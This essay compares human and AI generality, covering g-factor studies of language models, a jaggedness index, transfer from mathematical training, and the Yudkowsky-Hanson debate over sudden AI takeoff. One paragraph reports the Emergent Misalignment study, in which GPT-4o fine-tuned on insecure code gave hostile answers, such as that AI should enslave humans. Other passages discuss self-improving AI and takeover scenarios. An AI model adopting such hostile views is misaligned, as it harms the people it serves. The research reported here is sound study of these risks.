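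The multiple-demand network could be Spearman's common cause. But it fits process overlap theory at least as well, because it might contain several executive processes that scans can't separate. In either case, every task also needs other brain areas. For example, someone with a healthy multiple-demand network but damaged face areas can't recognise her friends from their faces.

### Do the findings conflict?

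A mind can have specialised parts for faces and language, a few expectations about objects and numbers, a network that helps with anything difficult, and a cortex that builds new specialised parts through practice, all at the same time. The surgeon has all of these. She acquired her skill at recognising chess positions in her forties, and it is now as narrow as any module.

The evidence counts against the more extreme views. People can learn to read and do calculus, which would be hard to explain if they could reason only with procedures that evolved for particular problems. Readers of different scripts also all use the same small area of the cortex, which would not happen if every area could learn anything equally well. Researchers still disagree about how much knowledge of particular subjects people are born with, and neither the Wason puzzle nor the experiments with infants has settled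 the question.

The evidence gives some support to both Yudkowsky and Armstrong. The multiple-demand network is the kind of shared machinery that Yudkowsky expects. But Thomson's dice and the lake model show that Armstrong's collection of specialised parts could produce all the patterns psychologists have found in test scores. If people's scores correlate across tests because abilities help each other develop during childhood, AIs that develop differently need not show the same correlations. AI models' scores do correlate across tests, but perhaps for other reasons.

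Dehaene's work matters more for adaptability than the positive manifold does. If people learn new skills by reusing older parts of the brain, what they can learn depends on what those parts can be made to do. Humans didn't evolve to read, but they can learn to because written words are made of small, sharp shapes that the visual system already handled well. By contrast, the signs of smoking in a photograph of the retina may be too faint or scattered for any part of the visual system to pick up, however long someone practises.

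## Are AI systems general in the way people are?

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also have a general factor, and it looks stronger than the human one. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed 591 models' scores on twelve tests as if the models were people. The tests covered subjects from school arithmetic to medical genetics, and every test correlated positively with every other. The average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people, and a single factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores.

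Newer models give similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 96 versions of leading models on twelve benchmarks in July 2026 and found that the largest component explained 79% of the variation. Four of these benchmarks imitate paid work, but they did not form a separate factor. Models' average scores on the other benchmarks predicted 77% of the variation in their scores on these four.

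Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives the lowest estimate. The first component captures about half the variation in its broader and patchier set of scores, but no other component comes close in size.

All of this concerns only the general factor. A general factor means that AI models differ mainly in overall ability, as the pocket calculators did.

### Why the figures are so high

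Part of the gap between models and people comes from the tests. A model doesn't get tired, so researchers can ask it hundreds of questions per test, and luck hardly affects the result. Ilić and Gignac's tests had a typical reliability of 0.97, where 1 would mean no random error. They think the subtests of a standard human intelligence test probably have a reliability of 0.75 to 0.80 in practice. Their tests were also all verbal, with no spatial puzzles, and verbal tests correlate with each other more than mixed ones do. In people, the correlation between verbal subtests is 0.55 to 0.60.

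Ilić and Gignac argue that some of the gap is still real, since even their shorter and less reliable tests correlated at 0.63. But most of the difference may disappear in a fair comparison. We can correct for random error by dividing a correlation by the reliability of the tests, which gives about 0.75 for the models (0.73 / 0.97) and 0.74 for people on verbal tests (0.575 / 0.775). With the test publisher's reliability figure of 0.88, the human correlation would instead be 0.65.

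Grouping models from different years also inflates the correlations between their test scores, because newer models tend to score higher across tests. Suppose ten models from 2023 and ten from 2025 take tests in poetry and chess, and the two scores are uncorrelated among models from the same year. The 2023 models average 30 points on both tests and the 2025 models average 80, with a standard deviation of 5 points within each year. Across all twenty models, the correlation between poetry and chess scores would be above 0.95.

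- The variance between the years is 25² = 625.
- The variance within each year is 5² = 25.
- The correlation between poetry and chess across all twenty models is 625 / (625 + 25) = 0.96.

Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of dates correlate more strongly because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Similarly, shoe size would correlate with vocabulary in a group of five-year-olds and fifteen-year-olds, because both increase with age.

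Researchers can adjust for this by measuring how far each model scores above or below what is expected for its release date. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, that adjustment lowers the first component's share from 90% to 77% across 19 models. Zhu splits the scores into three factors, and the adjustment lowers the first factor's share of what the benchmarks have in common from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of that 14.9-point drop is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval running from a 5-point rise to a 33-point drop. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) adjusts for model size instead, which lowers the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48.

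These adjustments may remove too much. Later and larger models are better, and if that is because of some general improvement, subtracting the trend removes part of what we wanted to measure. All three analyses still find positive correlations after the adjustments.

Developers train their models on much the same web pages and books, and adjusting for dates does not correct for this. A model that has absorbed more of this material will know more law and more medicine, even if nothing inside the model connects the two subjects. This resembles Thomson's dice, with documents in place of mental processes. Many of the 591 models were also modified copies of a few originals. Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models and removed near-duplicates, partly by comparing names, but models with different names can still come from the same original. Developers also try to do well on the same well-known benchmarks,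 which raises those scores together.

### Did reasoning models weaken the factor?

In late 2024, developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* argues that the general factor was already weakening by then and that reasoning models weakened it further. The table shows the first component's share on four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming.

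| Release period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 – February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 – March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April – September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 64% |

The last figure is almost useless because random scores for seven models on four benchmarks would give a share of 64% or more about one time in twenty, and more often with only four models.

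A better comparison adds a fifth benchmark, of graduate-level science questions, and has seven models in each of the middle two periods. The share falls from 92% to 77% between them. The paper attributes this to developers specialising, and argues that release dates can't explain it because each period was too short for much of a trend. But models improved a great deal during the earlier period, which lasted a year, so the 92% is probably inflated. Average scores also rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. When most models score near the top of a test, their scores differ less, which shrinks correlations. The same happens in studies of elite chess players.

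Zhu's result also counts against a lasting decline. By July 2026 reasoning models were common, and on a newer, harder set of benchmarks the largest component again accounted for 79%.

Specialisation does make some difference. Epoch AI found a second, much smaller component, which it calls "Claudiness". The models that scored highest on it were good at carrying out long tasks on a computer and worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on programming, but this did not make its models exceptional at mathematics.

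Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Yudkowsky's account of the mind fits the deep world, and Armstrong's fits the contingent one. Epoch AI treats the Claudiness component as weak evidence for the contingent world, which seems right because the component was only borderline significant.

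### Jagged compared with whom?

Factor analysis compares models with each other, so it can't detect a weakness they all share. If every model were equally bad at counting objects in a picture, none of the correlations would change. We have to compare models with people to find shared weaknesses.

*Jaggedness* is the unevenness of an AI's abilities compared with the usual human profile. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) credits the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with the phrase "jagged intelligence". In an earlier experiment, AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks but made it worse on others that looked similar, a pattern the study described as a "jagged technological frontier". *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) adds that the unevenness is often local and hard to see. A model may answer one question correctly and a nearly identical one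 incorrectly, with equal confidence.

Google DeepMind researchers have proposed a way to measure it. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, calculate a jaggedness index in three steps:

1. For each task, subtract the average human score from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation. The result, z, is how many standard deviations the model is above or below people.
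2. Replace any z above 3 with 3, and any z below −3 with −3, so that one extreme result can't dominate.
3. Take the standard deviation of the z-scores. This is the index, J.

With only two tasks, J is half the gap between the two z-scores. The worked example uses a mathematics competition with 15 questions (human average 6.24, standard deviation 3.5) and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles (human average 64.2%, standard deviation 22.8). For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the gap is 1.99 − (−1.02) = 3.01, so J is 1.50. The first two rows of the table are from the paper. The third row applies the same formula to the scores OpenAI published for GPT-5.2 Thinking in December 2025, and the last row applies it to a model that gets everything right.

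| Model | Mathematics | z | Visual puzzles | z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | +1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | +2.29 | 75% | +0.47 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 15 | +2.50 | 86.2% | +0.96 | 0.77 |
| Full marks on both | 15 | +2.50 | 100% | +1.57 | 0.47 |

The models seem to be getting smoother, but part of that result is built into the tests. Once a model has full marks in mathematics, it can only narrow the gap by improving at the puzzles. The index also can't reach zero, because even a model with perfect scores would beat people by more in mathematics than in puzzles.

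Harder tests can open the gap again. ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, puts a system in an unfamiliar interactive environment with no stated rules or goal. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it that September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. By December its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100%, though only with a special test setup, as Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports. So this gap may also be closing quickly. (The policy researcher Helen Toner nevertheless expects jaggedness to last.)

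J depends heavily on the choice of baseline. The mathematics scores in the example compare models with people who do competition mathematics, while the puzzle scores compare them with ordinary adults. Most adults would get hardly any of the mathematics questions right. If ordinary adults were the baseline for mathematics too, every model in the table would probably reach the limit of 3, and J would be 2.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.26 for Gemini 3 Pro.

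On this index, the human profile is also smooth by definition. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that individual people are uneven, which is why they use averages, and they call jaggedness "inherently anthropocentric". We can estimate an individual's unevenness on their scale from the correlation between tests. If two tests correlate at 0.5, which is typical for people, the gap between one person's two z-scores has a standard deviation of 1 and an average size of about 0.8. The average person's index would then be 0.4. About 7% of people would be at least as uneven as Gemini 3 Pro, and about one in 400 at least as uneven as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

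Two mental tests also make people's abilities look more even than they are. On a list of practical skills that included removing gall bladders, a surgeon would score 3, the upper limit, for that skill and near the average for most others. Because scores stop at 3, a chess player better than 99.9% of people would get the same score as a program that beats every player alive, so the index is a poor way to find narrow superhuman systems.

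The mistakes models make within a task are better evidence that they are uneven in a non-human way. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models and eleven people a search game in which the player has to find all the tokens hidden in a set of boxes without opening boxes needlessly. Each box yields a token only once. People averaged 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see a record of their earlier moves, so the hard part for them was remembering. The models always had the full record, but several still scored near zero on the hardest version with pictures, and GPT-5 improved from 0.63 to 0.99 when the same information was also written out in text.

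The strongest models were also erratic. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 over three identical runs of an easy picture version, with a standard deviation of 0.38. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro struggled with the same versions of the tests as people did. The other eight models showed no such agreement or the opposite pattern. The study included only eleven people, but the best models' agreement with them suggests that non-human weaknesses need not be permanent.

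### Do specialised systems beat general ones?

A jagged profile might be a passing flaw or a natural result of specialisation. Goldfeder and colleagues think it results from specialisation, which they say developers should embrace. They argue that animals able to live in many environments are rarely the best adapted to any one of them, and that the same should be true of AI. Their main example is AlphaFold, which greatly improved the prediction of protein shapes because its designers built and trained it for that one task. They doubt that an AI expected to both predict protein shapes and fold laundry will match a specialist at either task.

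Goldfeder and colleagues also point to *negative transfer*, in which learning one task makes a system worse at another. Training adjusts a model's parameters, which are the numbers inside it. If one task would be easier with a certain parameter set high and another with it set low, a model that learns both may settle on a value that suits neither. Some large models reduce the problem by sending different inputs to different groups of parameters, and Goldfeder and colleagues take this as evidence that specialisation works.

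That last argument makes the claim hard to test, because even a general model's win over a specialist counts as evidence for specialisation, on the grounds that the general model must have specialised internally. The disagreement that matters for forecasting is whether one system can contain enough specialised parts. Nobody disputes that a capable mind needs them, since people have them too.

The argument also assumes that both systems have the same resources, which is rarely true. Suppose one company spends $10 million on an AI for tax law alone. Another spends $5 billion on a general model, and 1% of that spending helps with tax law. The general model has had five times as much useful training, and its developer can afford this because it also has customers in other fields.

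In competitive programming, a general-purpose model has outscored a specialised one. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, OpenAI trained a reasoning model further on programming and gave it a hand-designed procedure for choosing which of its many attempts to submit. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that this specialised system scored 213 points under contest rules, about the middle of the field. A later general-purpose model, o3, scored 396 on the same problems without the special procedure, enough for a gold medal. But o3 also had much more training, including on programming, so the comparison shows what more training can do without isolating the effect of generality.

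In olympiad mathematics, too, a general model outscored earlier specialised systems. In 2024 Google DeepMind's specialised systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, one point short of gold. People had first translated the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took days. In 2025 a version of Google's general model Gemini scored 35, enough for gold, working in ordinary English within the contest's time limit. An experimental OpenAI reasoning model got the same score. Google had given its model specialist preparation, including extra training in mathematical reasoning, a collection of worked solutions and some hints about olympiad problems.

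Specialised systems still do well on small budgets. Faisal reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 contest on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of visual puzzles in the same series, with 91.25%, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner. The winning systems can run offline, without using a large commercial model. Stockfish can still beat the world chess champion while running on a phone. Goldfeder and colleagues are right that specialisation is efficient, but that doesn't mean the most capable system in a field will be specialised.

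General models can also use specialised ones. A language model that can run programs can use Stockfish to choose a chess move or AlphaFold to predict the shape of a protein, just as a surgeon can use a chess app on her phone to check a game. The combined system has the specialist's skill, even though the language model never learned it.

### The mathematics and cryptography of late 2026

The AI results of October to December 2026 were far beyond olympiad level.

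- **Algorithms.** In October, OpenAI published AI-generated methods for multiplying whole numbers in very slightly fewer than *n* log *n* steps, where *n* is the length of the numbers, as Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). Many experts had believed that no method could beat that limit.
- **Complexity theory.** In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. Aaronson covered these in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026).
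- **Topology.** In December, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026).
- **Cryptography.** On 30 November, Anthropic published a Claude model's results on lattice cryptography, a family of codes meant to resist quantum computers. They included a new attack, as The Record reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (December 2026). In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that unreleased models at each company had also found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

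Whether these results count against specialisation depends on what kind of models produced them. Claude is a family of general-purpose models, so Anthropic's results did not come from a program that could only study lattices. But these were internal models, and it is unclear from the announcements how much extra mathematical training they had. A general model given a year of intensive training in proofs would be partly specialised.

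OpenAI's models are not designed for a single problem, as AlphaFold is. They have produced results in algorithms, complexity theory and topology, and few human mathematicians do important work in all three. But a computer can check a finished proof in each of these fields, and developers can train a model intensively wherever they can check its answers automatically. The results are strong evidence of breadth within mathematics, but much weaker evidence about tasks such as running a company or calming a frightened patient, where answers are harder to check.

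### Does training in mathematics help with anything else?

If Epoch AI's deep world describes AI models, a model that gets better at mathematics should also get better at unrelated tasks. This is the far-transfer question again, and it is easier to study in AI than in people. Researchers can copy a model exactly, train one copy and use the other as a control. This also avoids a problem with human studies, in which people may try harder because they expect to improve.

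*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan et al., 2025) compared more than twenty models that developers had tuned for reasoning. For most of those that had improved at mathematics, the gains did not carry over to other fields. Huan and colleagues then trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone, using two methods. Copies that learned by imitating worked solutions often got worse at other tasks, an example of negative transfer. Copies that learned by reinforcement, where the model tries its own solutions and gets a reward for correct answers, also improved outside mathematics.

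The amount of transfer depends on the training method. One plausible reason is that imitation trains a model to adopt someone else's way of writing, which disrupts what it had already learned, while reinforcement mostly strengthens approaches the model could already produce.

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng et al., 2025) found a limit to how well reinforcement learning in one field improves performance in others. Cheng and colleagues assembled 92,000 problems in six fields and trained models on one field at a time or on all of them together. Performance in mathematics, programming and science improved even when the training problems came from another field. Performance in logic puzzles, simulation and reading tables improved substantially only when the model trained on problems of the same kind. The first three fields are common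 in the text that models learn from before reinforcement learning begins, and the other three are rare. That suggests the training was drawing out knowledge the models already had. It's a bit like Gick and Holyoak's hint, which could help students only if they had already read the fortress story.

Programming may help at the earlier stage as well. In *To Code, or Not To Code?*, Aryabumi and colleagues (2024) trained models on text with and without computer code. Including code modestly improved reasoning in ordinary language, by up to 8% in relative terms, even though the task involved no programming.

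In the most surprising case of transfer, narrow training changed a language model's general behaviour rather than its abilities. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, including statements that AI should enslave humans. Hours of a memory exercise have no comparable effect on a person's character.

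These experiments show that AI models' skills transfer only partly between fields. Transfer between mathematics, programming and science is larger than anything Sala and colleagues found in people, but it shrinks for tasks that were rare in the model's training. Developers seem to expect limits too. Epoch AI notes that they invest heavily in training data for particular industries, which they would have less reason to do if improvement in one field reliably spread to the rest.

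Weak transfer limits AI less than it limits people. A person has to learn ten trades one after another, but a developer can train one model on all ten at once and then run as many copies as the hardware can support. Epoch AI expects abilities to keep improving broadly even in the contingent world, as long as developers can afford the data and computing power for each one. An AI could therefore become broader than any human and still be worse than the surgeon at learning a game it wasn't trained to play.

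## Does the rise of humans show that AI could leap ahead suddenly?

Language models have gained breadth over several years, a few fields at a time. Humans may have advanced more abruptly. Humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor six or seven million years ago, which is recent by evolutionary standards, and their brains are still much alike. Yet humans have been to the moon, while chimpanzees survive largely because people protect some of their forests. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that an AI could go from weak to overwhelmingly powerful in a very short time.

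Yudkowsky's main opponent has been Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, who expects AI to improve gradually and in many places at once. They argued about it on a blog in 2008 and in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints both exchanges. "Foom" means a jump in one AI's abilities that takes weeks or hours instead of years.

### From chimpanzees to AI

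Yudkowsky's argument goes roughly like this:

1. Human and chimpanzee brains have much the same plan, though ours are about three times as large.
2. The gap in what the two species have achieved is immense.
3. Evolution had only a few million years to produce that gap, so it can't have redesigned the brain from scratch. A small change in design must be able to make a mind vastly more powerful.
4. Some AI design may be just as close to a vastly more powerful one without its developers knowing it.
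5. Whoever finds the missing change will have an AI as far ahead of its rivals as people are ahead of chimpanzees.

This is a claim about adaptability, since a newborn baby can do no more than a newborn chimpanzee.

The steps don't show how quickly AI could leap ahead. Modern humans appeared some 300,000 years ago but took up farming only about 12,000 years ago. Yudkowsky's claim that AI could leap ahead in weeks or hours rests on two further premises, that computers are much faster than evolution and that an AI could use its new abilities to improve itself.

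Step 3 also leaves open what kind of change made the difference. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that most of the differences between humans and chimpanzees "are almost certainly algorithmic". Neuron counts suggest that size matters more than he thought. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel found that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly the number expected for a primate brain of its size. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons and the chimpanzee cortex perhaps 7 billion. These counts can't rule out a change in how neurons are connected, but they show no sign of a radically new design.

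If brain size explains most of the gap between chimpanzees and people, AI developers have already made similar increases in scale. Between 2012 and 2020, the computing power used to train leading models doubled about every six months, so it tripled around ten times in eight years. The models improved a great deal, but no single tripling produced a comparable gap. Computing power is only a rough counterpart of brain size, though, and there could be a threshold that those models had not reached.

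Fossils don't show a sudden jump in brain size either. In 2024 Thomas Püschel and colleagues analysed seven million years of skulls and found that brains grew mostly by gradual increases within each species, not by leaps from one species to the next.

### Is generality all or nothing?

Thane Ruthenis, who works on AI alignment, makes a stronger claim in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023). He argues that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, "with nothing in-between", and that any system with it is far more capable than any without it.

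He compares generality to Turing-completeness, the ability to run any program. A set of rules that just misses the requirement can't do what a complete one can, but surprisingly simple rules can meet it. He also argues that any capable mind has to be general. The world is too big to model in full detail, so we summarise it, thinking about markets rather than each trader, or a ball rather than its particles. Each summary follows its own rules, and nobody knows in advance what the next one will look like, so he concludes that a mind must be able to model anything to cope with the world.

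The comparison with Turing-completeness doesn't help much, because even the laptop with an empty disk has that property. People differ from laptops in how efficiently they learn, and efficiency comes in degrees. The argument about summaries is better, but it doesn't rule out partial success, such as an AI that could handle nine out of ten new kinds of problem, which would be extremely useful.

Ruthenis allows that a system may take time to make full use of its general intelligence, as humans did during their long history as foragers. He thinks this delay would give AI developers little protection. In a weak general AI, the general part would have so little influence that researchers running experiments would mostly learn about the rest of the system. Today's models also have far more computing power than he thinks a general mind needs, so once training produced one, it might become strongly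 superhuman within a few more steps of the same training run.

In 2023 Ruthenis did not think language models were general. He said they had an enormous stock of ready-made abstractions, which they selected and filled in to suit the question, but no way to create new ones. He also expected that AI without true generality would be useless for intellectual progress. The proofs of late 2026 are a problem for that combination of views. Either the models that produced them are not general, and AI can make major discoveries without generality, or they are general, and AI crossed the threshold without a visible leap to total dominance. Ruthenis could answer that the models are still weak general AIs, but then it is hard to say what observation would count against his view.

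### Byrnes and the missing algorithm

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, thinks the decisive discovery is still to come. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that language models don't have it. His evidence is the human cortex, which he regards as a more or less uniform learning system made of about 100 million repeating units. Experiments on rewired and injured brains support the flexibility he describes, but only up to a point. Humans, who all share this brain design, have invented farming, science and rockets. A person can also learn to steer a new kind of robot by remote control in a few hours, without any further evolution.

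Byrnes makes unusually specific predictions about what will happen when someone finds this algorithm:

- Training a human-level AI from scratch will take about as much hardware as one gaming computer.
- Going from a system that seems irrelevant to one that outthinks people in essentially every field will take 0–30 person-years of research. The *AI 2027* scenario assumes millions.
- That stage will last two years at most, and possibly no time at all.

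None of this requires an AI that improves itself. He expects the new system to arrive in a world much like the one before it, possibly before its developers have finished testing it.

The cortex shows that a powerful learning algorithm exists. One argument that this algorithm is simple is that the genome is small. Three billion DNA letters at two bits each come to about 750 megabytes. Using LeCun's figures, storing the state of every synapse would take 400 million megabytes, over 500,000 times as much. Genes therefore can't specify a finished adult brain and must specify a way of building one through growth and learning. But 750 megabytes is enough to hold about a thousand novels. Even if only a small part of the genome concerns the brain, its instructions could contain dozens of separate tricks.

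Michael Nielsen, in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, points out that the diversity of life looked hopelessly complicated until natural selection explained it. That is a good reason not to rule out that intelligence has a simple core, but plenty of complicated things have complicated explanations, so it isn't a reason to expect one.

The way evolution works also counts against a sudden leap in AI. Evolution builds in small steps, and a step usually spreads only if it helps the animal that has it. If the brain's algorithm has twenty components, most of them were probably useful before the last one evolved, so engineers who rediscover them should get weaker but useful systems along the way. Byrnes expects these systems to attract little attention, because language models will already do everything the weaker systems can do. This may be right, but then the leap will be smaller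 the better language models get. For example, if language models can already do research mathematics, a new kind of AI that overtakes them will not be the first to automate it.

He compares his expected AI to AlphaZero, which started with only the rules of chess and surpassed the leading chess engine after four hours of training. Older chess programs took thirty years to get from beating a tournament amateur in 1967 to beating the world champion in 1997. A new method can clearly speed up progress, but AlphaZero's training used thousands of specialised chips and followed years of work on its predecessors.

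To explain why nobody has found the core algorithm yet, Byrnes pointed out that the Riemann hypothesis had also gone unproved despite a million-dollar prize. AI helped to prove it in November 2026. His point that a famous prize can go unclaimed for a long time still stands, but the proof weakens his claim that language models would remain research aids, like a search engine, and be naturally limited to existing human knowledge. In mathematics, at least, AI has gone well past that limit. If the core algorithm exists, AI may well help to find it.

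Byrnes has not abandoned the theory. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, which followed rapid progress in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, he discussed a qualitatively different next generation of AI. In July 2026 he added to his original post that the long series of efficiency gains in language models comes from their heavy use of data and computing power, so a brain-like AI would not need a similar series.

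### Hanson and the thousands of small insights

Hanson opened the 2008 debate with an imaginary company called UberTool. It plans to use its tools to build better tools, keep the improvements secret, and repeat until it can take over most of the world's industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents. Engelbart had the right ideas years before almost anyone else and a skilled team to pursue them, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, the team broke up, and other people developed the ideas. Hanson doubts that even a glimpse of modern software would have changed this, because useful tools also require "thousands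 of small insights" from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools did too little to improve the team's own abilities. A better mouse doesn't make its inventor much better at inventing. An AI that can redesign itself is different, which limits how much we can learn about AI from Engelbart.

In *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), Hanson attributes the human lead over chimpanzees to culture. Language let humans pass on what they learned more precisely, and free hands and more varied habitats let them use more of it. Chimpanzees have some culture, but culture brings only small benefits until a species has enough of it. A modest advantage could therefore have put humans over that threshold without any great improvement in how their brains work.

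This account also includes a sudden change, so it doesn't by itself imply that AI progress will be gradual. Hanson's argument for gradual progress relies on copying. Chimpanzees could not copy human culture, so they gained nothing when humans developed it. When farming and industry spread, latecomers could copy the pioneers, and many of them did well. He expects AI to be more like farming and industry because information leaks between companies and engineers use common standards.

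(The audience at the 2011 debate favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson remarked that contrarians usually win such debates.)

### Was evolution trying to build an engineer?

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, made an influential reply to the chimpanzee argument in 2018. He argued that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and breeding in forests, which they do well, rather than for inventing technology. When a change in circumstances made learning from others more valuable to our ancestors, selection began to favour it and they improved steadily. AI companies, by contrast, select for usefulness from the start. The AI counterpart of a chimpanzee should therefore be far more useful than a chimpanzee, and the step from there to human level should be smaller.

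Christiano's "slow" takeoff would still be fast by ordinary standards. He expects the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by 19% a year, compared with about 3% now.

Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020) criticises this reply, though working through it moved him only slightly towards expecting a very fast leap. One problem with the reply is that evolution always selects for reproductive success, and accumulating culture has greatly increased ours. If simple changes to an ape's brain would have made this possible, evolution did not produce them for millions of years, even though they would have helped apes reproduce. AI developers might overlook something similar.

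A commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* accepts that such simple changes probably existed and asks whether human engineers would miss them, as evolution did. Evolution can't plan ahead, and it acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from teaching things that will benefit other people's great-grandchildren. Engineers can look for changes with distant benefits, and thousands of them are doing so.

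They do miss things, however. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that adding the words "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic problems raised the score of a version of GPT-3 on one test from 18% to 79%. The added words brought out an ability the model already had. Yudkowsky's argument depends on easy, overlooked improvements like this one. But the trick helped much less on many other tests, everyone could copy it at once, and no company gained a lasting lead from it.

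### Toddlers and apes

Young children should outperform apes at most kinds of thinking if humans owe their success to a better general learning algorithm, but mainly at learning from others if they owe it to culture. Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues tested these predictions in 2007 with 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks involved space, quantity, and cause and effect. The social tasks involved communication, understanding what others intend, and copying a solution an experimenter had just demonstrated.

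| Average success | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a solution (one of the social tests) | 86% | 10% | 7% |

The children did no better than the chimpanzees on physical tasks, and the chimpanzees were better at using a stick to reach a reward. The children led by 38 percentage points on social tasks, but that lead falls to about 20 points without the copying test.

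Frans de Waal and other primatologists objected that the experimenters were human, so only the children were dealing with their own species. This could easily have lowered the apes' social scores, but it is less likely to explain why the two groups' physical scores were equal.

The gap between children and apes also depends on age. In 2014 Victoria Wobber, Herrmann and colleagues compared children with chimpanzees and bonobos between the ages of two and four. At two, they were again about equal on physical tasks. By four, the children were ahead and the apes had not improved. Children may be better learners whose advantage takes time to appear, or they may have spent those two years learning from adults. Both explanations fit the results, so the study of toddlers is weaker evidence for the cultural account than it first seems.

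### Explorers who starved where others lived

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes the strongest case for culture in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), partly by describing what happens to intelligent people without it. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran short of food at Cooper Creek in the Australian desert. The local Yandruwandha people ate cakes made from a fern called nardoo. Burke and Wills gathered and ate it too, but they did not prepare it the same way, and untreated nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. They kept eating but wasted away and died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

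In 1848, 105 men from Sir John Franklin's Arctic expedition abandoned their ships near King William Island, and all of them died. Inuit families had lived in the area for centuries. Some 55 years later Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island, learned from the Inuit how to dress and travel, and sailed on. (Franklin's men were also ill, and the island might not have fed 105 extra people however well they hunted.)

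These cases show that individual people can adapt only within narrow limits, at least when they are hungry and have a few months to live. They don't show that the human brain is nothing special, because explorers and locals have the same kind of brain, and only their different cultures can explain why one group did better. To learn what the brain contributes, we would need to compare different kinds of brains within one culture.

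In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg tried something close to that by raising a baby chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their infant son, Donald, for nine months. Gua learned to use a spoon and at first obeyed instructions at least as well as Donald. But she never learned to speak, and Donald started to imitate her food calls. One chimpanzee is weak evidence, but other apes later raised in human homes showed similar limits, so exposure to culture isn't enough without a brain that can absorb it.

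### A small change with slow effects

Like humans, some other animals can learn from each other what they couldn't have invented. In 2024 Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave 66 chimpanzees a box that released peanuts after a short sequence of actions. None worked it out in three months. After the researchers trained one chimpanzee in each group, 14 others learned it. That year Alice Bridges and colleagues also reported that bumblebees could learn a two-step puzzle from a trained bee, though no bee solved it alone.

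If other animals can do this, humans may differ from them only in degree. A difference of degree could have enormous effects. For example, suppose a group invents two useful techniques per generation and passes on a fixed share of everything it knows. Its stock of techniques levels off when the group loses as many per generation as it invents, at 2 / (1 − share passed on).

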